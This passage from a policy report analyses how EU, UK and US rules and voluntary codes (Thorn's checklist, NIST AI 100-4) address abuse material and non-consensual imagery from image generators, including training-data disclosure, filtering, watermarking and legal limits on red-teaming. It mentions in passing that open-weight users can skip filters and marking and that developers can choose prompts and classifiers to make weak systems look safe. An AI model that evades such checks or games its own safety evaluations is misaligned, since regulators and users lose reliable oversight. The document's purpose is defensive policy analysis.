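The company discloses that FLUX 3 trained on more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, from public datasets, private suppliers, users of its services and earlier FLUX models. It says it used no web crawlers. It names only one public dataset, Egocentric-100K, and none of the private ones, so outsiders can't check most of the sources for known problems such as those in LAION-5B.

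The summary describes the images, audio and video as "safety-filtered". The section on illegal content adds a link to a policy and one sentence, in which the company says it removes illegal or harmful material through preprocessing, deduplication and filtering. The section doesn't name a classifier, define "harmful", or give a threshold, an error rate or the number of images removed.

The template allows this because it requires a general description of the measures, but not disclosure of internal practices or trade secrets. Readers can't work out the amount removed either, because companies report the size of the data after preprocessing, and only as a range. For example, a company that removed 5% of its images and one that removed 0.01% could both tick "more than 1 billion".

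The information about synthetic data is more useful. FLUX 3 was trained partly on images made by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, so unsafe images from those models could have entered its training data unless the filters caught them. In *No Safe Dose*, LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of a collection made mostly with FLUX models. That rate can't be applied to FLUX 3, but a regulator could use the summary to ask how the company checked its synthetic images.

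California's AB 2013 produces even less information. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), published under that law, covers the whole FLUX family in three short paragraphs, with one general sentence on filtering. Neither document would help a researcher repeat the filtering or estimate its effect. A more useful summary would give the share of images removed for each type of harm and the filter's miss rate on a hand-labelled sample. The company could publish both figures without revealing how to evade the filter.

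Developers who want to correct a demographic imbalance may need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. The 2026 amendments let providers of any AI system use such data to find and correct harmful bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't do. They must then delete it. This exception could make better measurements possible than OpenAI's, which had to use caption words as a rough measure of gender balance. It doesn't require providers of ordinary image generators to look for bias.

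### Marking and removing images

For the output stage, the AI Act requires generators to mark their images as artificial in a machine-readable format. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

A mark can help a platform recognise a generated picture, but an intimate image of a real person is still harmful when marked. With open weights, a user can also skip a marking step that runs after generation, as they can an output filter.

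Once an image is online, EU law gives victims less certainty than American or British law. According to Shultz and colleagues, recent US and UK rules require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. They want regulators to search for such images themselves and to judge success by how much abuse they prevent, since the number of images removed can rise simply because people are making more of them.

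### Safety by Design and the NIST report

The first companies to sign the voluntary child-safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI and the visual-effects company Metaphysic. They agreed to publish their progress.

Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) turns the principles into a checklist. During development, companies should compare training files with hashes of confirmed abuse material, use a classifier to find suspected new material, and report what they find. They should also keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content to reduce the risk that a model will combine them. According to the document, abuse images have turned up in both the LAION-5B and NudeNet datasets. Many of the studies of erasure and guidance used NudeNet's detector to measure nudity, so developers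 also need to check the data behind their safety tools.

For deployment, Thorn recommends scanning prompts, uploads and outputs, and asks hosting sites to vet models before accepting them. During maintenance, companies should audit older models, remove those built for abuse, and keep testing their detectors on images from new generators. This testing matters because detectors trained on real photographs did worse on generated images in UnsafeBench.

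Thorn sells three of the measures on its checklist, namely hash matching, classifiers and red-teaming. Its advice may still be right, but the checklist gives no evidence of how well each measure works, so a company can't use it to decide where to spend limited money.

The signatories' public statements are hard to compare because the principles set no common test. OpenAI, for example, describes its data filters but doesn't say how much they removed. Civitai bans models made to imitate real people, which goes beyond the principles' focus on children.

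NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also called AI 100-4, is the American guidance that Baker McKenzie summarised. Much of it concerns watermarks, records of an image's origin, and tools for detecting synthetic content. For abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, it also covers red-teaming, hashes of confirmed images, and filters for training data, prompts and outputs. Filters miss some harmful material and block some harmless material, hash matching finds only known images and close copies, and people can remove an image's origin data or damage its watermark. NIST therefore presents the techniques as partial measures and requires none of them.

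| Instrument | Training data | Training and testing | Prompts and images | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban (binding) | Data cleaning, as an option | Refusal training, as an option | Filters and usage limits, as options | Duty to correct misuse |
| EU training-data summary (binding) | General description of sources and of measures against illegal content | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing on misuse |
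| EU marking rule (binding) | Nothing | Nothing | Machine-readable mark | Nothing on misuse |
| Safety by Design (voluntary) | Hash matching, removal, separation of content | Red-teaming and independent audits | Scanning of prompts, uploads and outputs | Audits of old models, reporting |
| NIST AI 100-4 (voluntary) | Filtering | Red-teaming | Filters, watermarks, origin records | Hashes of confirmed images, detection tools |

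### When testing is itself a crime

Generating images to measure how often a model produces child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. In Britain, it is illegal to make an indecent image of a child, whether with a camera or a computer, and a tester's good intentions don't make it lawful.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception, as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The proposal would permit testing but not require it. Because only authorised testers would be protected, a developer has to confirm that the scheme is in force and covers its staff before running any such test.

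Under recital 13, the ban doesn't prevent red-teaming in EU member states whose law recognises a "without right" defence, which means that the act is punished only when the person has no legal right to do it. A developer with offices in several countries may therefore be able to run a test in one country but not in another.

Where direct testing is illegal, developers must rely on indirect evidence. They can check the training data against hashes, test filters through an authorised organisation, or measure separately whether a model generates adult nudity and whether it generates ordinary pictures of children. A model that generates neither is probably safer than one that generates both. But none of these checks measures how often the complete system produces unsafe output, so the shared test that a unified pipeline needs is weakest for the most serious harm.

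### Requiring results or requiring measures

A law can require a result, such as a low rate of forbidden images, or particular measures, such as a filter on the training data. The argument for requiring results is that the best combination of measures differs between systems. A hosted service can rely heavily on filters before and after generation, while an open-weight developer has to put more effort into aligning the model itself. A rule requiring both to spend the same amount on each stage would waste money at one and leave the other underprotected.

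Required measures can also become outdated or cause harm. If a 2022 law had required the broad filters OpenAI used for DALL·E 2, developers might have had to keep using them after OpenAI found that they reduced the number of women in generated images. A list of measures can guarantee very little. Stable Diffusion 1.0 could have passed an audit that checked only for a licence, a user agreement and a safety checker.

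But a regulator has to verify results, and low rates take many images to verify. If a model's true unsafe rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no unsafe image in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, a tester who finds no unsafe images needs

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05$$

Testing for an unsafe-image rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 images, and testing for one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. OpenAI found no unsafe images for extremism on what appear to be 39 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 7.4%. The measured rate also depends on who chose the prompts and which classifier judged the images, and a developer who controls both can make a weak system look safe.

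The best argument for requiring some measures is that auditors can verify them. An auditor can confirm from logs that a company compared every training file with a current list of known abuse material, without generating anything illegal. The check also happens before release, which is essential for open weights because the developer can't recall the copies. With a rule, small companies would know what they have to do. The rule needn't lock in a weak method if it describes the task and lets companies change the tool.

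A law or code that requires a measure also needs to set a standard for how well the measure must work. An auditor who confirmed only that Alibaba had filtered the training data for its Wan video models would learn almost nothing about whether the filter worked.

The EU ban combines the two approaches, since recital 12 calls for both state-of-the-art measures and a demonstrable reduction. British law combines them differently. Under its "failure to prevent" offences, a company is liable if, for example, someone acting for it commits bribery, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures. Shultz and colleagues want similar liability for app stores, payment providers and web hosts. Extending it to model developers would give them a reason to keep the records that regulators now lack, though a court would still have to decide which procedures were adequate.

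The case for requiring specific measures is stronger for abuse material, because hash matching can be audited and testing the output directly is often illegal. Requiring a result is more practical for intimate images of adults, because testers can use pictures of consenting people. A model with open weights should achieve that result without its removable filters, and again after a short, ordinary fine-tuning run.
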